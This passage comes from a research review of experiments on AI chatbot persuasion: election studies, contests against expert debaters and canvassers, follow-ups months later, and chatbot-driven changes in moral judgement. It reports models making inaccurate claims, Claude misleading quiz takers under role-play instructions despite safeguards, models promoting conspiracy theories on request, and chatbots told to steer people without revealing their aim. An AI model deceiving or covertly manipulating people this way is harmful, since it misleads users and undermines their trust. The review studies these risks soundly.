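| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the US. A likely explanation is that Americans were more familiar with their candidates, since almost all of them must have had an opinion of Trump by 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier campaign experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. But the samples and some of the models also differed between countries, which may have contributed to the gap.

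The fourth experiment fits this pattern. Shortly before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs, 501 people discussed the proposal with a model, and Vargiu and Nai report effects of more than 10 points. The design also made large effects more likely, because the models never tried to persuade people who already agreed strongly. Strong opponents were assigned a model that argued for the proposal, strong supporters were assigned one that argued against it, and some people in each group talked with a control model instead. Most proposed rules for AI are probably less familiar to the public than either Trump or psychedelic drugs, so the effects on a procedure for setting an AI's values would more likely resemble those in Massachusetts or the UK than those in the US presidential race.

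### Tests of facts in the election experiments

In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that the evidence about which strategies worked was only correlational. The version under review included only the experiments on the presidential race and Massachusetts. In those experiments, the researchers had classified the models' arguments into 27 strategies and checked which were associated with more persuasion, but they had not experimentally varied which strategies the models used.

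The Canadian and Polish experiments varied how the models tried to persuade people. In Canada, half of the models had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after conversations with the standard model, but by only 2.5 after conversations with the model told to avoid facts. For Carney, the ban on facts made no detectable difference. In Poland, neither banning facts nor removing personalisation detectably changed the effect on vote choice, but the eight groups of about 265 participants were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

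The election models also made inaccurate statements, and in all three countries the models supporting the right-wing candidate made more. In the US experiment, the estimated gap in accuracy between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump models was about 35 points out of 100 in the first message and about 9 in the last. The same pattern appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies.

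Another AI system produced these accuracy scores, and some of them reflect more than factual error. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, partly because it rated them as subjective and one-sided. A second referee had asked whether such claims can be fact-checked. The scores are probably better evidence of which side's models were less accurate than of how often each side's models were wrong.

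### What remained after the US conversations

Lin and colleagues recontacted only the participants in the US presidential experiment, more than a month later. In the supplement, they report no sign that the 16% who did not return came disproportionately from the participants assigned to either model.

The regression that produced the 34% estimate for candidate preference, described at the start, gave higher estimates for other outcomes. The estimates for likelihood of voting were 39% among Harris supporters and 44% among Trump supporters, and those for choice of candidate were 50% for Harris and 63% for Trump.

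These retention estimates depend on whether the analysis adjusts for the rating participants gave before the conversation. If someone carelessly gives a first rating that is too low, both later ratings will look like increases, and part of the error will count as lasting persuasion. The researchers adjusted for the first rating to prevent this, a step they had not registered in advance. The supplement describes the unadjusted results as virtually identical, but without the adjustment the retention figures for likelihood of voting rise from 39% to 55% and from 44% to 56%. The unadjusted figure for candidate preference, 0.72, is probably a copying error, because it has the same value and interval as the result of a different analysis on the same page.

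Comparing the randomised groups directly avoids this problem but leaves too few people for a clear answer. The pro-Harris model raised Harris's share by 3.1 percentage points immediately after the conversations, and the difference was still 3.0 points at the follow-up. The pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 2.2 points, but that difference had disappeared by the follow-up. There is no obvious reason why persuasion would last fully for one candidate and disappear for the other, so chance probably explains most of the contrast.

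The US follow-up alone is weak evidence for any particular number, but its estimate of 34% is more believable because the much larger UK experiment, which used a sounder method, found 36% and 42%. Together, the two studies suggest that somewhat more than a third of an attitude change lasts about a month, at least for models of the GPT-4o generation.

### Persuading people towards the middle

Most of these models argued for one side, but Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had GPT-4o try to move people towards the centre. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how much support the next US administration should give Ukraine, with 4 meaning the current level. One group then talked for up to six minutes with the chatbot, which argued for the middle answer with arguments that depended on the person's side. This reduced polarisation, meaning people's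 distance from the midpoint, by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group.

The control chatbot also discussed Ukraine, with instructions to make people feel confirmed in their opinion and more confident of it. If it pushed some people further from the centre, the 20-point difference overstates the depolarising chatbot's effect.

Walter disguised the follow-up more carefully than the other researchers did. The invitation came from a different researcher account, and the survey had a new design and unrelated extra questions, so that participants would not connect it with the conversation. About 70% of them took part, on average 29 days later, and the effect was still statistically significant. Participants who didn't connect the two surveys had no reason to give the answer the researcher hoped for, so this is some of the best evidence that the lasting part of these effects is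 more than politeness, although significance alone doesn't establish how large that part was.

The middle answer here was to leave American support as it was, so moving people towards the middle also moved them towards a particular policy. In a consultation on AI, a chatbot that steered everyone towards the centre of each scale could likewise create an apparent consensus for whatever position the organisers had put there.

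In August 2025 Walter compared three ways of persuading 838 Americans to take a middle position on immigration. Some talked with GPT-4o, some talked with another participant who would earn $1 for changing their mind, and some read a list of arguments. All three methods reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. That figure is the change from people's own first ratings, not a comparison with an untreated group. Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so some of the rest would have drifted towards it without any persuasion.

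The three methods used the same set of arguments, which may be why they did equally well. If people are persuaded mostly by facts and arguments, as the UK results suggest, a chatbot should lose much of its advantage when the other methods use the same ones. As in the early studies, though, the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not professionals.

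## Expert human persuaders and a follow-up after five to ten months, 2025–2026

A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found models and humans about equally persuasive, but most of the human persuaders it covered had no special skill. Later experiments tested AI against stronger human persuaders, first lay people competing for cash prizes and then champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, one team also asked its participants for their opinions again, typically about ten months after the conversations.

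### A quiz with cash prizes

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion with a quiz. About 890 people answered ten two-choice questions online. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and the quiz takers knew they might be getting bad advice.

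Participants earned £5, and £10 bonuses went to the 50 most persuasive human partners and to the quiz takers with the most correct answers.

| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it told the truth and lowered it by 15 when it lied, compared with 8 points in each direction for the human partners.

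Claude's lead over the human partners was clearest when they tried to mislead quiz takers, who went along with 46% of Claude's attempts and 35% of the humans'. When the advice was truthful, quiz takers followed Claude 89% of the time and humans 85%. That gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers dropped 12 questions that almost everyone working alone had answered correctly.

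In a second experiment, with questions about conspiracies and personal finance, DeepSeek v3 did better than human partners only at persuading people to choose wrong answers. This may be partly because people who already get about 70% of the answers right have less room to improve than to get worse.

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the models' safeguards failed to stop them from misleading people. But the researchers had told the models that the quiz was a role-playing game with a consenting partner and that lying was "part of the fun". A model that lies under those instructions might still refuse a plain request to mislead voters, although most of the models Costello and colleagues tested promoted conspiracy theories when asked.

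Claude's advantage over the human partners began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question of the quiz, while the humans' persuasiveness stayed constant. The decline came from Claude's deceptive attempts. When it argued for right answers, people followed it as readily at the end of the quiz as at the start. People who had resisted a wrong answer from Claude were less likely to follow its later advice, but resisting a human partner had no such effect. These exploratory analyses suggest that someone who repeatedly uses one chatbot to mislead the same people would lose credibility with those who notice.

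The researchers did not contact the quiz takers again, so the experiment provides no evidence about how long the false beliefs lasted.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

An earlier comparison with experts, by Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had used written messages. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues moved the contest to live typed conversation. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The 295 human persuaders belonged to five groups:

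- randomly selected lay people;
- winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament;
- debaters who had competed at world championships;
- debaters who had also received coaching;
- professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week ahead.

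The first three experiments covered ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

AI changed opinions more than any of the human groups did. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than that (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts AI's lead over both debaters and canvassers at about 5 points. In the first two experiments, AI's lead over the human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies. It was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those who were fairly supportive. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which matters for consultations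 on AI because few participants will know the subject well.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether a few exceptional humans did better than AI despite its large average lead, and found none. Of 318 estimates for individual persuaders, three were significantly higher than AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 if every person had been exactly as persuasive as AI. Persuaders within a group also differed little from one another, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so recruiting more debaters or canvassers of the same kind would be unlikely to turn up someone who could match AI.

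The experiments included no experienced negotiators or politicians, who might do better. All the persuaders also had to type to strangers, whereas canvassers normally work face to face, where rapport may count for more. Some earlier research suggests that meeting in person wouldn't change the result much, since political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

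For the second experiment, the researchers gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. After this coaching, the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI.

The same experiment included a version of the AI that had to write at human speed and length. Software delayed its replies and gave it a target message length. If earlier messages had been too long, the software lowered the target, so the average length ended up close to the debaters'. With these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

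The limits cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7 points. They also found the limited AI more human.

The UK experiments of 2025 had already linked information density to persuasion, and the link appeared here too. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average effects across the human groups and AI models. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no detectable advantage over humans.

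This is better evidence than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the AI with restricted output. But the restriction changed the speed and length of replies as well as the number of claims. A long, quick reply might also persuade people by looking expert, or by giving them less opportunity to think of objections.

Organisers of a consultation on AI could limit how much AIs write when arguing a position and how quickly they reply. On this evidence, these limits would remove the AIs' advantage over well-prepared human debaters, leaving the two about equally persuasive.

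Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and also with people's sense of having learned a lot. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, sees persuasion by facts as a good sign that people are reasonable, which is fair if the facts are true. People seem willing to follow evidence, but in a 14-minute conversation they can't easily tell which evidence is real.

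### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give people concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

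Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 23.1p) and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p (0p to 12.8p). The AI therefore raised it by 10.8p more than the canvassers did (6.4p to 15.1p). This difference is a more reliable summary than the ratio of about three to one, because the canvassers' true effect could have been almost zero. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

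Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that donations of fractions of a pound may be weak evidence of how people give in real life. The money was also a bonus from the study, which people may give away more easily than their own savings. The result still shows that AI can change what people do as well as their ratings on a scale.

The 19.7-point rise in petition signing described earlier came from separate experiments on political action by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, AI conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points and donations to the organisation behind the petition by an average of 8p. People also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

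The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act. Giving facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Instructing the model to choose freely among all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

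Similarly, across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how much their support for the petition rose (0.87), but its correlation with signing was indistinguishable from zero (−0.15).

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effects on attitudes and behaviour as uncorrelated, but the experiments had so few conditions that the true relationship is uncertain. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies also differed little in how much they raised signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

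Neither petition experiment had a follow-up. Whether the effect lasts matters less for a petition than for an opinion, because a signature still counts after the signer has lost interest. The same applies to a vote or a written submission to a consultation.

Other writers doubt that these effects will be as large outside paid experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be difficult. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, the results should be visible, and finds no evidence of them. The lack of visible results is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass persuasion, but it is weaker evidence about covert or small-scale uses, which would be hard to notice.

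Linch places current AI between an ordinary person and a typical professional in overall persuasiveness. This is compatible with the experiments, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships and capturing public attention, while the experiments tested single conversations with people who were paid to stay.

### The September 2026 follow-up

Hackenburg and colleagues added a follow-up to the November 2026 revision of their paper. They had surveyed 2,782 people again in September, five to ten months after the conversations, with a median gap of ten months. Earlier follow-ups of conversations with AI had stopped at one or two months.

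| Persuader | Effect straight after (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, or between 3% and 26% of the original 12.9 points. The human persuaders' remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, although the researchers report that AI was still more persuasive.

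The researchers registered their plans for the four experiments in advance, but not for the follow-up. This matters more for small effects. A different choice about whom to include or what to adjust for might make an effect of 1.9 points statistically insignificant, while no reasonable change to the analysis would make an effect of 12.9 points disappear.

Many participants did not return for the follow-up. The researchers reweighted the answers so that the people who came back resembled the original sample, and calculated bounds on how far the missing people could have changed the result. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the researchers measured. It would not help if people who had enjoyed being persuaded were more willing to answer another survey than otherwise similar people who had not.

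The four experiments had 6,923 participants, so at least 40% of those eligible must have answered the follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had gone back entirely to their old opinions, AI's average effect across the whole group could have been as low as about 0.8 points. This calculation is rough and its assumption is pessimistic, but it shows that the follow-up is stronger evidence that most of the effect disappeared than that some of it survived.

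The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment another chance to donate about four and a half months after their conversation. The conversation with AI had no detectable effect on this second donation, though the charity kept the money from the first. Giving may depend more on a persuasive request at the time than on any lasting change in how people see the charity.

### Politeness or real persuasion

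The 1.9 points that persisted don't establish whether the other 11 were partly due to participants being polite to the researchers. The comparison between AI and human persuaders provides further evidence on this question.

AI changed participants' ratings by 5.6 points more than debaters did. Participants had as much reason to be polite after talking with a debater as after talking with AI, and nobody had told them which they were talking to. Politeness could therefore explain the difference only if AI made the desired answer more obvious or made people more eager to give it.

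The sizes of the declines support the same conclusion. AI's effect fell by 11.0 points and the humans' effect by 6.9. If politeness had at first added the same amount to both effects and then vanished, it could explain at most 6.9 points of either decline. The other 4.1 points of AI's decline would need another explanation, most likely real changes of opinion that faded. The estimates are too uncertain to rely on the exact figures, but they make it unlikely that politeness wearing off explains all of AI's decline.

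The timing also suggests that politeness towards the researchers doesn't explain all of the fading. Such politeness should mostly end with the session and be gone within a month. In the UK experiments of 2025, 36–42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month, compared with 15% here after five to ten months. If the effects faded in a similar way in both cases, much of what was left after a month disappeared later.

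The quiz independently shows that models can change what people believe when a wrong answer could cost them money. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for correct answers, so they had a reason not to accept a wrong one out of politeness, but Claude still misled them. Politeness could still explain results in studies of political opinions, where a participant loses nothing by moving a slider.

### How far the effects can be called lasting

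In the follow-up, about 85% of AI's effect on policy opinions had gone after a median of ten months. The remaining 1.9 points are comparable to the 1.2 points by which a campaign advertisement moved a candidate's favourability in the study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, although they measured that effect straight after people watched the advertisement. In October 2026, Linch still described the reduction in conspiracy beliefs as persisting two months later. That may be right for conspiracy theories, but it is a poor guide to how long AI's effects on policy opinions last.

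Hackenburg and colleagues had recruited canvassers partly because earlier field experiments had found that long doorstep conversations could change political attitudes durably. In the follow-up, however, the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared too. The fading therefore doesn't seem to be specific to AI, and may be what usually happens after one typed conversation with a stranger about a familiar political issue.

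Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effects faded faster than the humans' did, since AI kept at least as large a share of its effect. Faster fading had seemed plausible because AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little time for the careful thought that tends to make a change of mind last. But the humans' share, 5%, is based on a remaining effect of only 0.4 points, which is too imprecise to establish that AI keeps a larger share.

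The participants had also been free to read the news and talk to other people for most of a year. Some may have met counter-arguments, and others may have forgotten the conversation. If a consultation returns to the same question, a reminder might restore much of the effect with little effort in people who forgot, but repeating the original message should achieve less with people who have heard good arguments from the other side.

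## Changes in moral judgement, 2026

Most of the experiments described so far concerned policies, candidates or matters of fact. The organisers of a value-setting procedure also need to ask moral questions, such as whether an AI should lie to spare someone's feelings or break a promise to prevent harm. Facts alone can't settle these questions, because two people can agree about all the consequences of a lie and still disagree about whether the AI should tell it.

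Moral judgements might be harder to change than other opinions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that people connect moral principles with their core values, rely on emotion to judge right and wrong, and distrust moral advice from machines. But people also resist moral arguments because they suspect the speaker's motives, and a machine may seem to have no motives.

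It is also unclear how long a change would last. If changes in political opinion fade mostly because people hear counter-arguments, changes in moral judgement should last longer, since few people hear arguments against a manager promoting a relative in the month after such a conversation. If forgetting causes most of the fading, both kinds of change should fade at about the same rate.

### Stricter and more lenient ratings

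In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

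Participants rated each act, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating for four of the acts, and talked about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs, for the other four. This within-person design compares each participant's ratings under both conditions, so it needs fewer people than a comparison of separate groups.

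The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. If the rating was 5, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed to steer people with questions and comparisons, without revealing its aim. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts again. The chatbot had argued for a stricter view with only 26 of them.

| Acts | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
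|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shifts were 1.25 points towards strictness and 0.50 towards leniency, or about 16 and 6 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The standardised effects look much larger, with a Cohen's d of 1.58 for strictness and 0.83 for leniency. The paper reports a d of 1.05 for leniency after two weeks, but gives two different values for strictness, 2.07 and 2.27.

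These values are high partly because the researchers grouped the acts by their first rating, which narrows the spread of ratings within each group and so inflates d. In a pilot test, different people's ratings of the same act had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Dividing the changes in rating by that figure instead gives roughly 0.5 for strictness and 0.2 for leniency.

Sorting by first rating also causes regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low ratings drift back towards the average. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have drifted anyway. This drift does not show in the table's neutral row, because that row combines high and low ratings, which drift in opposite directions.

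To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the neutral acts into those initially rated above 5 and those rated below it. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the session, so the conversations probably did have an immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, ratings fell significantly for the neutral acts that had started above 5, while ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency stayed about level.

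If ratings of the neutral acts fell and the others did not, the gap between them narrowed, so the effect of arguing for leniency shrank. The researchers instead interpret this pattern as evidence that the persuasion lasted. The two-month result on conspiracy beliefs had a similar weakness. About 20 people were too few to give a clear answer on the effect of arguing for strictness. The paper's claim that the effects strengthened over two weeks is therefore not convincing.

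*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgement of a moral dilemma after a model argued against it. This result has a similar problem, because some participants who were wavering might have changed their answer anyway.

Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader.

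### Models that argue from rules or consequences

Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model can pass on a way of reasoning about morality. They gave one version of GPT-4o utilitarian instructions and another deontological instructions. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because they break a moral rule, even if they would produce more well-being. If a self-driving car can save five people only by deliberately hitting one, a utilitarian would tell it to do so and a deontologist might forbid it.

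The researchers measured both ways of thinking with a method called process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. Participants judge 20 harmful acts. In ten cases the harm produces the better overall result, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject it. The method gives each person two scores:

- **Utilitarian score (U):** the share of acts they reject when the theories agree, minus the share they reject when the theories conflict.
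- **Deontological score (D):** the share they reject when the theories conflict, divided by 1 − U.

Someone who rejects nine of ten acts when the theories agree and five of ten when they conflict has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. This person cares about both consequences and rules, which a simple count of utilitarian answers would not show.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their assigned model before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. The scores in the table appear to be in standard deviations, since they average zero over all groups and sessions.

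| Score | Model | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Each model raised the score that matched its instructions by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the deontological group's score had fallen significantly but was still well above its starting level. The utilitarian group's score had also fallen, but not significantly. Lyu and colleagues suggest that how long the effect lasts may depend on the type of moral principle.

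The data don't support that conclusion. The utilitarian group declined by 0.16 and the other group by 0.23, and chance could easily produce that difference. The 95% confidence interval for the utilitarian decline, calculated from the reported test, runs from about −0.04 to 0.36, so that group could have lost as much as 43% of its gain in two weeks without the researchers detecting it.

After adjusting for the small initial difference between the two randomised groups, about 57% of the gap in their deontological scores and 83% of the gap in their utilitarian scores remained. These figures are similar to retention as defined earlier, except that the experiment had no untreated group. They exclude the 34 of the original 160 participants who did not complete all three sessions.

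### Deferring to a moral adviser

A moral argument can change someone's judgement because they find the reasons convincing or because they defer to the adviser. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate these explanations in three UK experiments with everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point slider between the selfish and the altruistic option.

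In the first experiment, which had 189 participants, those who read advice for the selfish option answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read advice for the altruistic one. GPT-4o wrote all the advice. Attributing it to a philosopher made little difference to how persuasive it was, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second, 490 people asked a chatbot for advice on other problems before it advised them on a moral dilemma. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless answers to the earlier problems. It told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated this version much less trustworthy than the sensible one, but its later moral advice was about as persuasive.

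The third experiment, with 663 people, used only advice for the selfish option. A bare recommendation, followed by a restatement of the dilemma, moved people 6.9 points towards selling the laptop online. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging from the average for the two groups, but chance could explain the difference between the groups. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated, moved people 6.9 points the other way.

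Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it seems good enough. But no group reread the dilemma without a recommendation, and a reminder of the extra $100 may have influenced some people on its own.

In the UK policy experiments, by contrast, models that gave more facts were more persuasive. According to one theory, changes of mind last longest when people have considered them carefully. If people change their moral judgements mainly by deferring to the model, those changes should fade quickly. Landes and colleagues did not survey their participants again, so they could not test this. People also defer to AI outside experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked whether their choices were acceptable and adopted the AI's moral language.

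### Intellectual humility

Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. Psychologists usually treat it as a stable trait. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had 200 Americans discuss intellectual humility with GPT-4.1 for about 12 minutes. The model asked them to explain the idea, apply it to situations and think of their own examples. Another 200 talked with the model for about as long about healthcare, pets or firefighters. Everyone rated six statements about themselves from 1 to 7, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong."

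The humility conversation raised the average score by 0.19 points more than the other conversations did, or about 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Fourteen days later, among the 346 people still in the study, the difference was still 0.19.

This is the best evidence from the three two-week follow-ups because it has the largest sample and a proper control group. But the confidence interval for the change over those 14 days runs from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.09, so the effect could have fallen by half without the researchers detecting it. If it halved every two weeks, about 3% would remain after ten weeks.

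Participants also learned from the conversation how a humble person would answer the questions. Some may have remembered this without becoming more willing to change their minds, and Mahjabin and Baten had no behavioural test to distinguish the two. They also did not test whether people who became humbler were easier for the next chatbot to persuade.

### Larger samples and longer follow-ups

Teng and colleagues chose their sample size to detect large effects. Failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that an effect is permanent, because small samples can detect only large declines and two weeks is little time for a slow one to show. Small experiments can also exaggerate the original effect, since a modest effect reaches statistical significance only when chance makes it look bigger.

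Larger experiments on related subjects have found smaller effects. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, found that prejudice immediately fell by 0.12 standard deviations among 1,108 Americans. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to no conversation or to one in which GPT-4o argued for transgender rights by appealing to their moral values. The conversation made people's feelings towards transgender people 4.1 points warmer on a 0-to-100 scale, after adjusting for initial feelings. A week later the difference was 1.6 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

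The estimated effect on agreement with statements about transgender rights did not shrink in the same way. It was 0.10 points on the agreement scale immediately and 0.12 a week later. But more than half of the participants did not return, and the later estimate was no longer significant after Crabtree and colleagues weighted the answers to account for this. It is therefore unclear from the follow-up whether the effect on these more general beliefs lasted.

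*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) followed participants for much longer. GPT-3.5 tried to persuade Americans that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. Of the 632 initial participants, 350 were still taking part after 18 weeks.

| Time after the conversation | Gap in attitude change between the groups (Cohen's d) |
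|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.42 |
| 1 week | 0.26 |
| 7 weeks | 0.14 |
| 18 weeks | 0.13 |

The gaps between the persuaded group and the control group at 7 and 18 weeks were indistinguishable from zero, so this comparison gives no clear evidence of an effect after the first week. Sheen nevertheless concluded that the change had lasted, because the persuaded group was still 0.3 points above its own starting level on a 9-point scale. The comparison with the control group is the better test. However, the decline in the gap could be due to chance, so some of the effect may have lasted. A follow-up that ended after a week would have made the effect look much more durable than the later results suggest.

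### Changing a judgement or changing a value

In the study by Teng and colleagues, the same 26 people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on which way the chatbot argued. The conversations therefore changed their judgements of particular acts without making them stricter or more lenient in general. The researchers describe these results as changes in moral values, but a value influences how someone judges many cases, including new ones.

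The chatbot also had only a small overall effect on how much punishment people thought an act deserved, and this effect had disappeared after two weeks. Someone who really cared less about favouritism might want a milder punishment for it, although the chatbot's instructions concerned only how immoral the act was. If a consultation asks about particular cases, a change in how people judge those cases would be enough to affect the result.

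Lyu and colleagues came closer to measuring a value, because their scores combine 20 judgements. But the follow-up used the same dilemmas participants had discussed, so they could have remembered 20 separate conclusions without adopting a principle.

Their second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect extended to 11 policies the models had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The researchers estimated that the deontological model lowered agreement with ten of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 7-point scale by raising people's deontological scores. The utilitarian model had no detectable effect on agreement through people's utilitarian scores.

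These estimates depend partly on the correlation between people's deontological scores and their policy views. The researchers randomly assigned the models but not the scores, so the correlation may reflect other differences between people, such as religion. They also measured the policy views in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether any wider effect lasted.

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* used a more demanding test to study how people learn from the results of moral decisions. After a learning task, 834 people in the UK reported their moral convictions and divided £200 between pairs of charities, one favoured by cost–benefit reasoning and the other by moral rules. Researchers could give the same test, along with unfamiliar dilemmas, several months after a chatbot conversation. If the chatbot had changed one of people's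 values, both their donations and their answers to the new dilemmas should still differ from a control group's.

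## Repeated, unprompted and everyday exposure, 2023–2026

In nearly all the experiments described so far, participants had one paid conversation, usually with a model instructed to change their minds. In most real use, people return to the same chatbot week after week, often for practical tasks, and nobody has told it to argue for a policy. They choose whether to raise a political or moral question. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that six leading chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025.

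Everyday use could influence people more or less than these experiments suggest. Small shifts could add up over months, or people could get used to a chatbot's opinions and stop responding to them. A model with no instructions to persuade probably changes people's views less in each conversation, but people have far more conversations with such models.

### Several sessions with the same people

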